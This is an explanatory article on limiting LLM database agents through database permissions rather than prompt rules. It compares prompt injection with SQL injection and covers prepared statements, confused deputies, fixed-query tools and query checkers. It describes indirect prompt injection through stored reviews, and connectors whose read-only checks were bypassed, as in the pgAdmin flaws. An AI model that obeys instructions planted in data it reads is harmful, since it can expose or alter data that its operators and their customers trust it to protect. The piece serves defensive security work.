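# Containing language model agents with database permissions instead of prompt rules

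## How does an agent turn text into a database query?

Organisations keep much of their data in databases, such as orders, invoices, patient records and crime reports. Getting an answer from a database has usually required someone who can write SQL, the standard language for reading and changing data in tables. Developers now connect language models to databases so that people can ask questions in ordinary words instead. The model writes the SQL, and a program runs it.

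This convenience creates a security problem because the model bases its queries on all the text it receives, some of which strangers may have written. Whoever deploys such a system can try to limit it by writing instructions for the model or by setting permissions in the database, a method that predates language models. These limits work very differently because of how a question becomes a query.

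### Tables, roles and the database engine

The *Concepts* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data.

Take an online shop whose database has four tables. The table `customers` holds names and contact details, `orders` holds purchases, `reviews` holds comments on the products, and `staff_salaries` holds what the shop pays its employees. Anyone may write a review, including people who have never bought anything. The shop is young and has six orders:

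| order | customer | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 50 |
| 2 | Ana | 100 |
| 3 | Ben | 80 |
| 4 | Ben | 120 |
| 5 | Chloe | 90 |
| 6 | Chloe | 160 |

An SQL query describes the result that someone wants and leaves the method to the database. This one finds the customer who has spent the most:

```
SELECT customer, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM orders
GROUP BY customer
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 1;
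```

It adds up the amounts for each customer (150 for Ana, 200 for Ben, 250 for Chloe), sorts the totals from highest to lowest and returns the first row (Chloe, 250). SQL can also change the database. INSERT adds rows, UPDATE alters them, DELETE removes them, and DROP can remove a whole table. A tool that accepts any SQL will therefore accept destructive statements too, unless something stops it.

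The database engine is the software that parses, authorises and executes queries. It often runs as a server, separate from the application users see. According to PostgreSQL's *Architectural Fundamentals*, the server process manages the database files, accepts connections from client applications and acts on the data for them. Each connection opens under a role, a named identity in the database. PostgreSQL's *Database Roles* explains that a role can represent one user or a group, and that the role that owns a table can assign privileges on it to other roles. A privilege is a right to perform one kind of operation on a table, column or other object. However, a superuser, the most powerful kind of role, bypasses the permission checks, according to PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes*.

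The database engine identifies the requester by the role that opened the connection. If the shop's chat assistant connects as a role named `shop_agent`, the engine checks every query against the rights of `shop_agent`. It has no information about the person typing in the chat window unless the application supplies some.

PostgreSQL's *The Path of a Query* describes the stages that then process the query. A parser checks the query's syntax and builds a tree from it. A rewriting stage applies stored rules, such as replacing a view (a virtual table defined by a query) with the underlying tables. A planner compares different ways to get the result and picks the one it estimates will run fastest, and an executor fetches the rows and returns them. These stages are all conventional software. They take in the query, the role and the data, and none of them has access to the conversation that produced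 the query.

### Prompts, tool calls and agents

A language model receives text, called the prompt, and generates more text. The developer of an application usually puts standing instructions at the start of the prompt. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls these instructions the system prompt and says they describe, in natural language, what the application is for. A prompt rule is a restriction that the developer writes in the system prompt and asks the model to follow.

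Text alone changes nothing in a database, so the model needs a tool to act on one. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explains the process. The developer describes the available operations and the form of their inputs. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments. The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation (a database query is one of Anthropic's examples) and sends the output back to the model with the next request. In Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own." There is therefore always ordinary program code between the model's words and the shop's data, and the database connection belongs to the application.

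An agent is a model that can call tools and act on the results. Simon Willison (2025) recorded a definition that an Anthropic employee gave at a company event: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." The agents discussed here have a tool that runs database queries.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose the shop's manager asks the agent whether the best customer is happy with the shop.

1. The application assembles a prompt from the system prompt, descriptions of the tables and the manager's question.
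2. The model outputs a tool call containing SQL, perhaps the query above.
3. The application passes the SQL to the engine over its connection. The engine checks the query against the privileges of the role and runs it.
4. The application turns the result, "Chloe, 250", into text and adds it to the prompt.
5. The model either answers or calls the tool again. Here it still lacks half the answer, so it writes a second query, this time for reviews under Chloe's name, and the loop continues from step 3.

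In many systems the model fetches the table descriptions itself. *Build a SQL agent*, a tutorial for the common LangChain framework, includes a complete run in which a model finds which genre has the longest tracks on average in a sample database of a digital media store. The model calls a tool that lists the eleven tables, then one that describes the two relevant tables, then one that checks its draft query, and then one that executes the query. It gets five rows back and writes its answer. The checking tool makes another call to a language model, with a list of common SQL mistakes to look for, so it may catch errors but enforces nothing. If the engine reports an error, the model receives the message and can rewrite the query and try again.

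*Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (2026) gives the loop in formal terms. In slightly simplified notation, let Cₜ be the text that the model has received by step t, sₜ the query that it writes at that step, and D the database. Then:

```
Rₜ   = ExecSQL(sₜ, D)
Cₜ₊₁ = concat(Cₜ, Rₜ, sₜ)
```

In the first line, the engine runs the query. The second line appends the query and its result to the text so far, and the combined text becomes the model's input for the next query. If the agent retrieves a review at the second step, that review is still in the input when the model writes its fifth query, unless the application removes it.

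Some systems run only one query per question. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an early LangChain design that works this way, the SQL chain. Its prompt contained the table descriptions, the question and a template with fields for the query, the result and the answer. The framework stopped the model at the result field, because the model would otherwise have invented a result. The framework then ran the query, inserted the real rows and had the model complete the answer. LangChain's other design, the SQL agent, could run several queries for one question. The paper mostly used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, but the difference between a chain and an agent depends on how the framework connects the model to the database, not on which model it uses.

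Designers also have reasons besides security to keep the loop short. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) describes an agent that stops after executing its first query, because repeated queries over very large datasets can be expensive without improving the answer. Other designs are intermediate, as in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, where Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) compared two systems on a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime records. The simple pipeline writes one query and runs it. The full pipeline first filters out questions that look irrelevant, then has the engine check each query without executing it, and gives the model up to three attempts to write a valid one.

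Retrying fixed all 160 queries that failed the first check. The simple pipeline still did better than the one with retries when the prompt included detailed rules and four worked examples, with 91.5% of its results correct compared with 87.5%. The relevance filter in the pipeline with retries rejected the same eight of 96 legitimate questions in every run.

Security depends on which text returns to the part of the system that writes SQL. In the full pipeline of Rao and colleagues, error messages return to that part, while result rows go only to the part that writes the answer. In a chain, the rows arrive after the only query has run. In both designs, a misleading row can distort the answer but cannot influence a query in that run. In an agent with the full loop, each result can influence the next query.

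### Where untrusted text enters

Untrusted text is any text the agent reads that someone other than its operator could have written. It matters because a language model does not receive data and instructions through separate channels, as NIST points out. The system prompt, the question and the database rows all arrive as one body of text. In a prompt injection, the model follows text as an instruction although the application supplied it as data. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an older attack in which a program lets input meant as data run as part of a query.

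The most obvious way to attack the agent is to type instructions into the chat as a user, which is called a direct injection. The risk depends on who the users are. The shop's manager has little to gain from attacking the shop's own assistant, but if the shop opens the same assistant to customers, every message becomes untrusted. The user may also be another program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an SQL agent that other agents can call with their own questions.

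An indirect injection arrives through content that the agent retrieves, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent and only has to write something it will later read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides an instruction to the model in a CV that a recruitment system will score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both direct and indirect injection. For a database agent it helps to distinguish them, because an indirect injection acts through another user's session. If a stranger posts a review containing an instruction on Monday, the agent can follow it on Thursday, when the manager asks a question and the agent is working with the manager's level of access.

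Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) write in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* that prompt injection usually occurs when an agent reads unsanitised data from the database and places it in a prompt. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that translate questions into SQL, also lists instructions embedded in database records as a threat to those systems.

Rows can enter the model's context before it has written any SQL. The description tool in LangChain's tutorial returns the definition of each table the model names, plus three sample rows. The tool in *LuthorSQL* (2026) also prints three sample rows per table. In the shop, the agent may therefore read three reviews in full when a manager asks only how many there are. The *LuthorSQL* tool shows at most 20 rows per query, and Rao and colleagues pass only the first ten to the model that writes the answer. These caps limit how much stored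 text reaches the model, but one row is enough to carry an instruction.

Table descriptions often include comments that explain what a column means. *Skeletons Matter* (2025) gives an example in which each column has a short explanation and sample values. Its main tests omit the comments but keep three sample values per column, so leaving out the comments does not keep stored data out of the prompt. The operator's own staff normally write the comments, so outsiders have less opportunity to insert text there than in the reviews. They have more opportunity if the shop imports a supplier's database with its comments.

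Finally, many agents have tools besides the query tool, and some of them read files. The contents of those files, such as a supplier's price list or a customer's letter of complaint, enter the same prompt as everything else.

### Where a restriction can sit

The shop does not want its assistant to reveal anyone's salary. It can write a prompt rule telling the model never to query `staff_salaries`. It can also have the assistant connect to the database under a role that lacks permission to read that table.

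Real systems often put restrictions in both the prompt and the database permissions. The system prompt in LangChain's tutorial contains an instruction to make no statements that change data. The tutorial also warns developers to scope the database connection's permissions as narrowly as possible, which "will mitigate, though not eliminate" the risks. However, its demonstration code opens the database file without a read-only setting, so no database permission enforces the instruction (the tutorial does label its tools as unfit for production). Similarly, the test application that Pedro and colleagues built had a connection that could reach every table and run any kind of statement, and any restrictions were in the prompt.

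Rao and colleagues protect their data from changes in three ways. Both of their systems connect to the database through a read-only role. The longer versions of the prompt tell the model not to write statements that change data. In the full pipeline, application code between the model and the engine also rejects any query that contains certain keywords. Only the role protects the simple pipeline under every version of the prompt, because the shortest version is a single sentence with no rule about changes.

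If only a prompt rule protects the salaries, the model receives that rule in the same input as the manager's question and the strangers' reviews, and the outcome depends on what the model then writes. If the database role lacks the privilege to read salaries, the model may still write a query for them, but the engine returns an error. The engine checks only the role and the query, not the text that led the model to write it. It therefore refuses the query whatever the reviews contain, including text that no tester has thought of, provided that the shop has set up the role correctly and the engine works as designed.

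David C recommends deterministic safeguards of this kind, which sit outside the model and constrain what the system can do. But denying the agent access to `staff_salaries` doesn't ensure that it reports Chloe's total correctly, or stop a false review from slanting its summary of what customers think, because both tasks involve only data that the agent may read. For any agent with a database connection, the question is therefore which properties hold whatever text the model reads, and which depend on the model behaving well.

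## How was SQL injection brought under control?

Untrusted text was a danger to databases long before language models. For almost thirty years, attackers have typed SQL into web forms and tricked programs into running it. Programmers now have a defence that works whatever the attacker types, but many programs still don't use it.

### How a visitor's text becomes part of a query

Suppose the shop's website has a login page, and `customers` also holds each customer's login name and password. (A real site should store only a scrambled form of the password.) A textbook example of unsafe code builds the query by joining pieces of text:

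```
query = "SELECT customer FROM customers WHERE login = '"
        + login + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

The programmer wrote the parts between double quotation marks. The variables `login` and `password` hold whatever the visitor typed. If Ana types `ana` and `tulip7`, the program sends this to the engine:

```
SELECT customer FROM customers
WHERE login = 'ana' AND password = 'tulip7'
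```

SQL uses single quotation marks to show where a text value begins and ends. When a customer tries to log in as `O'Brien`, the apostrophe ends the value after the O. The parser then tries to read `Brien` as SQL, and the customer gets an error.

O'Brien did this by accident, but an attacker can do it on purpose and choose the rest of the input so that the whole query is valid SQL. The altered query might ignore the password or return other customers' details. If the engine accepts several statements at once, the attacker may also be able to change or delete data.

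The database engine can't separate the programmer's text from the user's because the program joins them into one string before sending it. The parser receives that string with no record of who wrote which part. The altered query is also valid SQL that a programmer could have written deliberately.

The first public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) explained how visitors to some websites could attach their own commands to a page's query. The author had tested only Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 and asked readers whether other database products had the same flaw. Microsoft had reportedly replied that the flaw was not a problem.

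### Filters, escaping and stored procedures

The simplest defence is a filter that rejects input containing suspicious words, such as SELECT or DROP. This blocks a customer who writes "please drop the parcel at the back door". It also misses attacks that the filter's author did not foresee, because SQL has many ways to express the same thing. In a joint alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI say that cleaning input in this way may prevent some attacks, but that it is brittle and hard to enforce at scale, and that attackers can often get around it.

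Escaping keeps the visitor's text but marks the special characters in it. In SQL, two apostrophes in a row inside a text value stand for one apostrophe, so a program that turns `O'Brien` into `O''Brien` lets this customer log in.

Escaping apostrophes protects only quoted values, and numbers in SQL don't need quotes. If a page looks up an order by its number without checking that the input is a number, an attacker can add SQL without using an apostrophe. The *Phrack* article described this gap in one type of Microsoft web page, which doubled apostrophes automatically but was still vulnerable through numeric fields. Another type left all escaping to the programmer. The article advised programmers to escape every text value and check that every number consists of digits. This can work, but programmers have to remember to do it in every query, and a site may have hundreds.

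The best option, according to rain.forest.puppy, was to use stored procedures. A stored procedure is SQL code that the database keeps under a name. A program calls it by that name and passes the visitor's input as parameters, so the program no longer writes any SQL around the input. However, the software company Synopsys and Ionescu (2016), in an article for IBM, both warn that a procedure remains open to injection if it builds a query by joining strings and then executes it.

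### How a prepared statement works

A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, keeps the SQL command separate from the user's input. MySQL, a widely used open-source database system, introduced prepared statements in 2004, according to CISA and the FBI. For the login page, the process has four steps.

1. The program sends the query with placeholders where the values will go:

```
SELECT customer FROM customers
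WHERE login = $1 AND password = $2
```

2. The engine parses this text and builds the tree that represents the query. The tree contains two comparisons, each with an empty place for a value. The structure of the query is now fixed.
3. The program sends the visitor's input separately, and the engine assigns each value to its place. Programmers call this binding.
4. The engine executes the query with the bound values.

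If a visitor types `O'Brien`, the engine looks for a customer with that login name. If the visitor types an entire SQL statement, the engine treats that as a login name too, and presumably finds no match.

The difference lies in the order of the operations. Let T be the programmer's text and v the visitor's input. Then, in simplified notation:

```
joined strings:       execute(parse(T + v))
prepared statement:   execute(parse(T), v)
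```

In the first line, the parser works on text that includes v, so the visitor can influence the tree. In the second, the tree depends only on T, so no value can change the structure of the query. This guarantee covers untested inputs and doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. David C considers SQL injection properly mitigated by this method, unlike prompt injection.

The guarantee holds only if the programmer uses the placeholders. Synopsys points out that Java's `PreparedStatement` object offers no protection if the programmer has already joined user input into the query string. Some database libraries only imitate prepared statements. They insert escaped values into the query text and send the engine the complete query, so safety again depends on the escaping.

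Placeholders can stand only for values, not for parts of the query's structure such as table names, column names and sort direction. If the shop lets visitors choose how to sort a product list, the program can't bind the chosen column's name. It has to select the name from a fixed list that the programmer wrote.

A query with the right structure can still return data to the wrong person. Suppose a page shows an order when the visitor supplies its number, and the program binds the number correctly. If the programmer forgot to check whose order it is, Ana can ask for order 5 and see Chloe's order. Prepared statements don't address this authorisation mistake.

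### When stored input causes the harm

A program can store an attacker's text safely and still allow an injection later. This is second-order SQL injection.

Suppose the shop's registration page uses a prepared statement. An attacker registers under a name that contains SQL, and the engine stores the name exactly as typed, without running it. That night, a reporting program reads each name from `customers` and puts it directly into the text of a new query that totals the customer's orders. The engine now parses the attacker's text as part of the query and runs it under the reporting program's role, which may have more privileges than the registration page's.

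The prepared statement on the registration page worked correctly, but it protected only its own query, and the harm came from a different one. Escaping would not have helped either, because the doubled apostrophes exist only in the query text. When the database engine parses the value, it turns each pair back into a single apostrophe and stores that.

The author of the reporting program probably trusted the names because they came from the shop's own database. But storing a text does not make it trustworthy. The remedy is to bind values in every query, wherever they come from. Finding the places where this has not happened can be difficult, because the program that accepts the text and the program that misuses it may have different authors and be years apart. (Stored prompt injection follows a similar route, with an agent in place of the reporting program.)

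### Making unsafe queries impossible to write

One overlooked query can be enough for an attack, so a large organisation needs some assurance about all its queries. Explanations differ on why programmers kept writing unsafe queries. Litchfield, in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, an early Black Hat security conference paper, blamed a lack of understanding or complete ignorance of the problem. In 2024, CISA and the FBI still blamed developers' inattention to good practice. Google's security engineers came to think it was unreasonable to expect programmers to make every query safe.

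Their reasoning appears in a technical report by Kern (2025), *Safe Coding*. Kern uses the term "risky operations" for operations that are safe only if a certain condition holds when they run. For example, a function `db.Query(sql)` that runs any text as a query is safe only if untrusted input has not shaped that text.

A function that calls a risky function can become risky itself. Kern imagines a function `getWidgetsBy(criterion)` that joins its argument into a query and passes the result to `db.Query`. Other programmers may call it from many places without seeing the query inside. To know whether the program is safe, someone has to trace where the argument comes from in every call. Kern considers it unrealistic to expect developers to do this correctly each time.

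Testing cannot show that a program is safe either, because tests cover only some inputs and a safe program must handle all of them, including those an attacker will choose.

Google solved this by removing risky operations from ordinary application code. Programmers must instead use what Kern calls safe abstractions, which are modules that anyone can call without meeting a safety condition, because the code inside the module ensures that the condition holds. Experts still have to check that code by careful reasoning, but it is usually a small and stable part of the program.

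The programming language can enforce much of this through types, which determine what values a function accepts. For example, a query function might accept only a type called `TrustedSql`. The library would let programmers create a value of this type only from text fixed in the program's source code, with placeholders for everything else. If a programmer joins a visitor's input into a query, the result is ordinary text and the program does not compile, so the mistake never reaches a customer even if reviewers miss it.

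Kern reports that this approach has nearly eliminated SQL injection at Google. This is the company's own account, and Google can impose rules on its programmers that a small software firm or a volunteer project may find hard to enforce. Still, the result supports the explanation, because changing the tools nearly eliminated flaws that telling developers to be careful had not reduced to an acceptable level.

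### Limiting the damage

All these defences aim to prevent an injection. The second line of defence was least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions it needs.

Early websites often ignored this principle. In rain.forest.puppy's example of typical page code, the page connected to the database as `sa`, the administrator account of Microsoft SQL Server. An injected command had the same access as the page's own queries, which in this case meant the whole database. Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, in *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, described a flaw in another Microsoft database engine that let an attacker embed program code in a query. Microsoft's web server ran database commands with the rights of the operating system, so a remote attacker could take full control of the machine.

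Least privilege limits the damage an SQL injection can do to what the database role allows, but it doesn't fix the flaw. Suppose the shop's login page connects under a role that can only read `customers`. An attacker who injects SQL through this page can't read `staff_salaries` or delete orders, because the engine checks the altered query against the same privileges as the original. The attacker can still log in without a password and copy the customers' contact details, because the page needs to read that table.

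In 2026, attackers exploited a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in Metabase, a program that companies use to draw charts from their databases and that often has wide access to them. The flaw let someone who had never logged in gain administrator control. Metabase's developer disclosed the attack in August, and MITRE's *Metabase SQL injection via password reset endpoint* (2026) records the flaw as critical.

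Metabase stores working logins for the databases it reads. As Heaton (2026) explains in *The dashboard tool with your database password*, attackers could steal these logins and read anything the logins gave access to. The laptop maker Framework told its customers that attackers had taken names and email addresses through its copy of Metabase. How much a company could lose depended partly on the privileges it had given Metabase's login, perhaps years earlier.

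### How common is SQL injection now?

Prepared statements have been available in MySQL for more than twenty years. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. He says a decade of breaches then led to better methods and safer defaults, and that SQL injection is now rare in websites. He gives no figures for this, and the public counts measure something slightly different.

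The best-known count comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks types of weakness by how often they occur in newly reported vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are. SQL injection came second, up from third the year before. The list draws on 39,080 vulnerability records, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) notes that the number involving SQL injection grew by almost 1,000 in a year.

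The growth does not show that programmers are making the mistake more often, because the total number of records also rose and more of them now list the type of weakness. Each vulnerability counts once, however many people use the product. A flaw in a website that a company wrote for itself normally gets no record. The ranking therefore shows that developers still ship products with the flaw, but it can't refute the claim that SQL injection is rare in websites.

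Attackers use only some of the flaws that researchers report. CISA catalogues the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and MITRE publishes a separate ranking of the weaknesses behind them. SQL injection was eighth in the 2024 ranking. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* reports that it dropped out of the top ten in the next ranking, and that some kinds of attack may be under-reported because they are hard to detect.

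However, CISA's review of vulnerabilities in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 names SQL injection among six core drivers of real attacks, according to the security company Oligo Security. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the review also found that 41.5% of the catalogue's entries involve types of flaw that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA attributes the persistence of these flaws to the culture of software companies, not technical difficulty.

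The number of flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because one flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of organisations. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Its developer, Progress, issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June, but by then the attackers had stolen data. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

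This campaign prompted the 2024 alert, in which CISA and the FBI called SQL injection a persistent defect in commercial software. They urged executives to have their companies' code formally reviewed, and noted that others had considered the flaw "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

New cases have appeared in 2026. In September, Markovic reported in *Hackers exploit SQL injection flaw to steal patient data* (2026) that attackers had obtained names, national identity numbers and contact details from a Polish supplier of medical software. In November, the makers of WHMCS, a billing program for web hosting companies, fixed a flaw that could expose customer records to someone who had not logged in, according to *WHMCS SQL Injection Could Expose Customer Data and Admin Password Hashes* (The Hacker News, 2026).

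Not every recent data leak belongs in this series. Japan had a wave of leaks from web systems in 2026, and Metabase was the only product that the country's incident response centre named as a target. But *Japan Sees Sharp Rise in Web Data Leaks Amid Mobile API Abuse* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that many of the attackers abused the interfaces behind mobile apps, and that most of the published cases include too little detail to tell how the attackers got in.

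David C may well be right about websites, since many programmers now use tools that bind values by default. The remaining cases don't reveal a weakness in prepared statements. In August 2026 a second Metabase flaw became public, in a feature that lets viewers filter a shared chart by entering a value. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-72899* (2026) explains that the program offered these values as parameters but did not bind them safely. It joined them into the query text, the mistake that *Phrack* described in 1998.

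## Can an agent's queries be restricted the same way?

A prepared statement protects a query because the programmer fixes its structure before any untrusted text arrives. An agent, however, reads the manager's question, the table descriptions and perhaps a few reviews before it decides which tables to query and how to combine them. The shop wants an agent because no programmer could write all those queries in advance.

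As before, let T be the programmer's text and v the visitor's input. Let M be the model, P the operator's instructions together with the user's question, and u any untrusted text that the model has read. Then:

```
prepared statement:   execute(parse(T), v)
agent:                execute(parse(M(P + u)))
```

The last line has no T. The model writes the whole query, and u is part of what it reads beforehand.

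Suppose a stranger's review leads the agent to query `staff_salaries`. The review needn't contain any SQL, since the model writes the query itself. The query is valid, so the parser accepts it, and the payroll office may run the same one every month. Even if the model used a placeholder for every value, the query would still return salaries, because the harm lies in the choice of table.

In an ordinary application, a tool that ran any SQL a user's input produced would count as an SQL injection flaw, as Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out. For many agents, running such SQL is the tool's purpose. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.)

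### Why the model can't separate the two

If the engine can't distinguish wanted queries from unwanted ones, the alternative is to make the model ignore instructions in reviews. David C explained in December 2025 why this is hard. SQL separates instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

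Researchers are working on detecting injected instructions, training models to prioritize the operator's instructions, and marking which text is data. David C thinks these methods can make attacks harder. But they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, and he thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof.

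He advises assuming that an attacker can use any tool the agent can use, and asking what the worst outcome would be. If safeguards outside the model still leave too much risk, the task may not suit a language model.

### The confused deputy

David C would rather treat prompt injection as an attack on a confused deputy than as a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its requester, who gets it to use that authority on the requester's behalf. The term dates to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

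Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging information. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep statistics about its use there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

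Hardy found no sensible check to add. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and Tymshare would have had to update a list of forbidden files whenever it added another such file. The code was correct when it was written, but became unsafe when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one applied to a particular file.

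His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to give.

The shop's agent is in a similar position if `shop_agent` can read salaries. Someone who writes a review can't read them, but the agent can, and the engine checks only the agent's role. However, programmers can repair Hardy's compiler, because they know which lines write statistics and which write debugging output, and can give each the right authority. A model has no such lines, so even if the shop gave it separate capabilities for the manager's requests and the public's, it would still have to choose which capability to use after reading text from both. David C therefore calls language models "inherently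 confusable" deputies.

The shop can still give the agent less authority. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that has read a public review may do only what any member of the public may do. The agent could look up the shop's best customer and then read her reviews, but it couldn't query the orders after that.

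### How far does the comparison with SQL injection hold?

David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. He bases this on his own experience with security professionals who know web applications well and assume the two problems are alike. Someone who assumes this may expect prompt injection to have an equivalent of the prepared statement. He also warns readers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

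He is right about the remedy. Summers and colleagues, approaching the problem from databases, similarly argue that a remedy for SQL injection can work on syntax because SQL has a well-defined parser, whereas a model's behaviour is probabilistic and opaque. Developers can check that a program binds every value by reading it, but they can't tell from a prompt whether a model will ignore a hostile review. SQL injection persists because some developers don't use the remedy, but prompt injection would persist even if every developer used every defence now available inside the model.

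Much of the remaining history does apply to agents. Filters for suspicious words are even less effective against prompt injection, because ordinary language has far more ways than SQL to express the same thing. Safely stored text can still do harm when an agent reads it later, and least privilege still limits the damage. A developer can keep the general query tool away from an agent, just as Google kept risky functions away from its programmers. David C draws on this history when he predicts a similar wave of breaches if developers build models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

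The comparison is also more useful for a database agent than for a chatbot that summarises CVs. The database agent's output goes to an engine with a strict grammar, so its queries can be restricted exactly even though the model is inexact.

### Fixed queries as tools

The strictest restriction brings the prepared statement back. The developer writes a set of queries with placeholders and offers each one to the agent as a separate tool. Google's *Tools*, a page in the manual for its MCP Toolbox, gives the example of a tool that looks up a flight by airline and flight number. The shop might offer a tool called `total_spent`:

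```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE customer = $1
```

The model outputs the tool's name and a value such as "Chloe", and the application runs the query as a prepared statement. In the earlier notation, the engine computes execute(parse(Tᵢ), v), where the model chooses i from the developer's list and supplies v. If no query on the list reads `staff_salaries`, these tools can't reveal a salary, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

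Google recommends custom tools like this for applications. It also supplies a tool that runs any SQL, but considers it typically safe only while a developer is watching. It calls letting a model run arbitrary queries in production "highly dangerous".

An attacker can still influence which query runs and with what value. If the shop opens the agent to customers, Ben might get it to call `total_spent` for Chloe. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* describes a similar case where a chat agent can read a table containing everyone's orders. Telling the agent to enforce the access rules is "typically not sufficient" to protect those orders, so Google Cloud recommends a tool that takes the customer's identity from outside the agent's control. In the MCP Toolbox, the program can fill in the identity from the user's login token, which prevents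 the model from supplying a different name.

Developers can also lose the guarantee by making the tools too flexible. The Toolbox's template parameters insert a table or column name into the query text before the engine parses it. This is string joining again, and Google warns that it is prone to SQL injection. It advises developers to restrict such a parameter to a list of allowed values.

A fixed list of queries doesn't keep hostile text out of the prompt. If the tool returns reviews to the model, a hostile review may lead it to call another tool on the list or give a false answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design, the action-selector pattern, in which the model picks a predefined action but receives no feedback from it. Text in the database then can't influence the model, but the model also can't use the result of one query to choose the next. For example, the agent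 can't find out that Chloe is the best customer and then look up Chloe's reviews.

The main drawback, as Summers and colleagues object, is that developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. The shop's manager may ask for the best customer one week and for the customers who stopped buying after a price rise the next. Each new kind of question needs a programmer, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary. Datadog Security Labs also observes that agents often need more open-ended tools than traditional security practice would allow.

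Microsoft's SQL MCP Server is a compromise. The developer lists the tables, views and stored procedures that agents may use, and sets which roles may read or change which fields. The agent gets seven general tools, for operations such as reading, updating, deleting and aggregating records. It fills in a structured request, which conventional code called a query builder turns into SQL. In a blog post, Microsoft (2026) called letting models write SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age". Its reason for the design is that models are not deterministic, and that the complex queries people most want from them are also the most likely to contain subtle errors.

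The builder always produces the same SQL from the same request, and only queries that the developer's configuration permits. It cannot check whether the request is a good one. If the agent's role may delete reviews, a misled model can request a deletion and the builder will write a valid DELETE statement. The protection therefore comes mainly from the permissions in the configuration, and Microsoft suggests switching off the deletion tool where data loss is a concern.

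### Checking the query before it runs

Many connectors let the model write any SQL and check each query before running it. A crude checker searches for forbidden words, while a better one parses the query and allows only certain kinds of statement. The agent can still answer unforeseen questions, as long as its queries only read data. This doesn't protect the salaries unless the checker also looks at which tables the query uses.

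Let s be the query text. The checker reads it with its own parser, and the engine then reads it again:

```
if allowed(parse_checker(s)):
    execute(parse_engine(s))
```

This guarantees something only if the two parsers agree on every s and the rule `allowed` covers everything that could do harm. Connectors have failed both conditions.

pgAdmin, a widely used program for managing PostgreSQL databases, has an AI assistant that can query the database. It runs the model's queries inside a read-only transaction, a group of statements in which the engine refuses changes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12045* describes a flaw in this wrapper. Someone who could influence the stored content that the assistant read could use prompt injection to escape the restriction and run any SQL with the privileges of the pgAdmin user's database role.

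pgAdmin (2026) released a fix in June. The new version used a parser called sqlparse to confirm that the model's text was exactly one statement. In July a second flaw became public. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-17351 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, sqlparse and PostgreSQL could disagree about how to read a quoted text value. The checker could therefore count one statement where the engine found several. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) adds that PostgreSQL itself rejects such text if the program sends it as a prepared statement, which may contain only one command. The flaw affects versions before 9.17.

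Datadog Security Labs had found a simpler form of the problem in Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL. This connector also ran the model's text in a read-only transaction, but it accepted several statements at once, and the restriction lasted only as long as the transaction. The fix was to send the text as a prepared statement and to discard the connection after each call. The prepared statement has no values to bind and is used only to make the engine enforce the limit of one statement, so the limit doesn't depend on a separate parser that might read the text differently.

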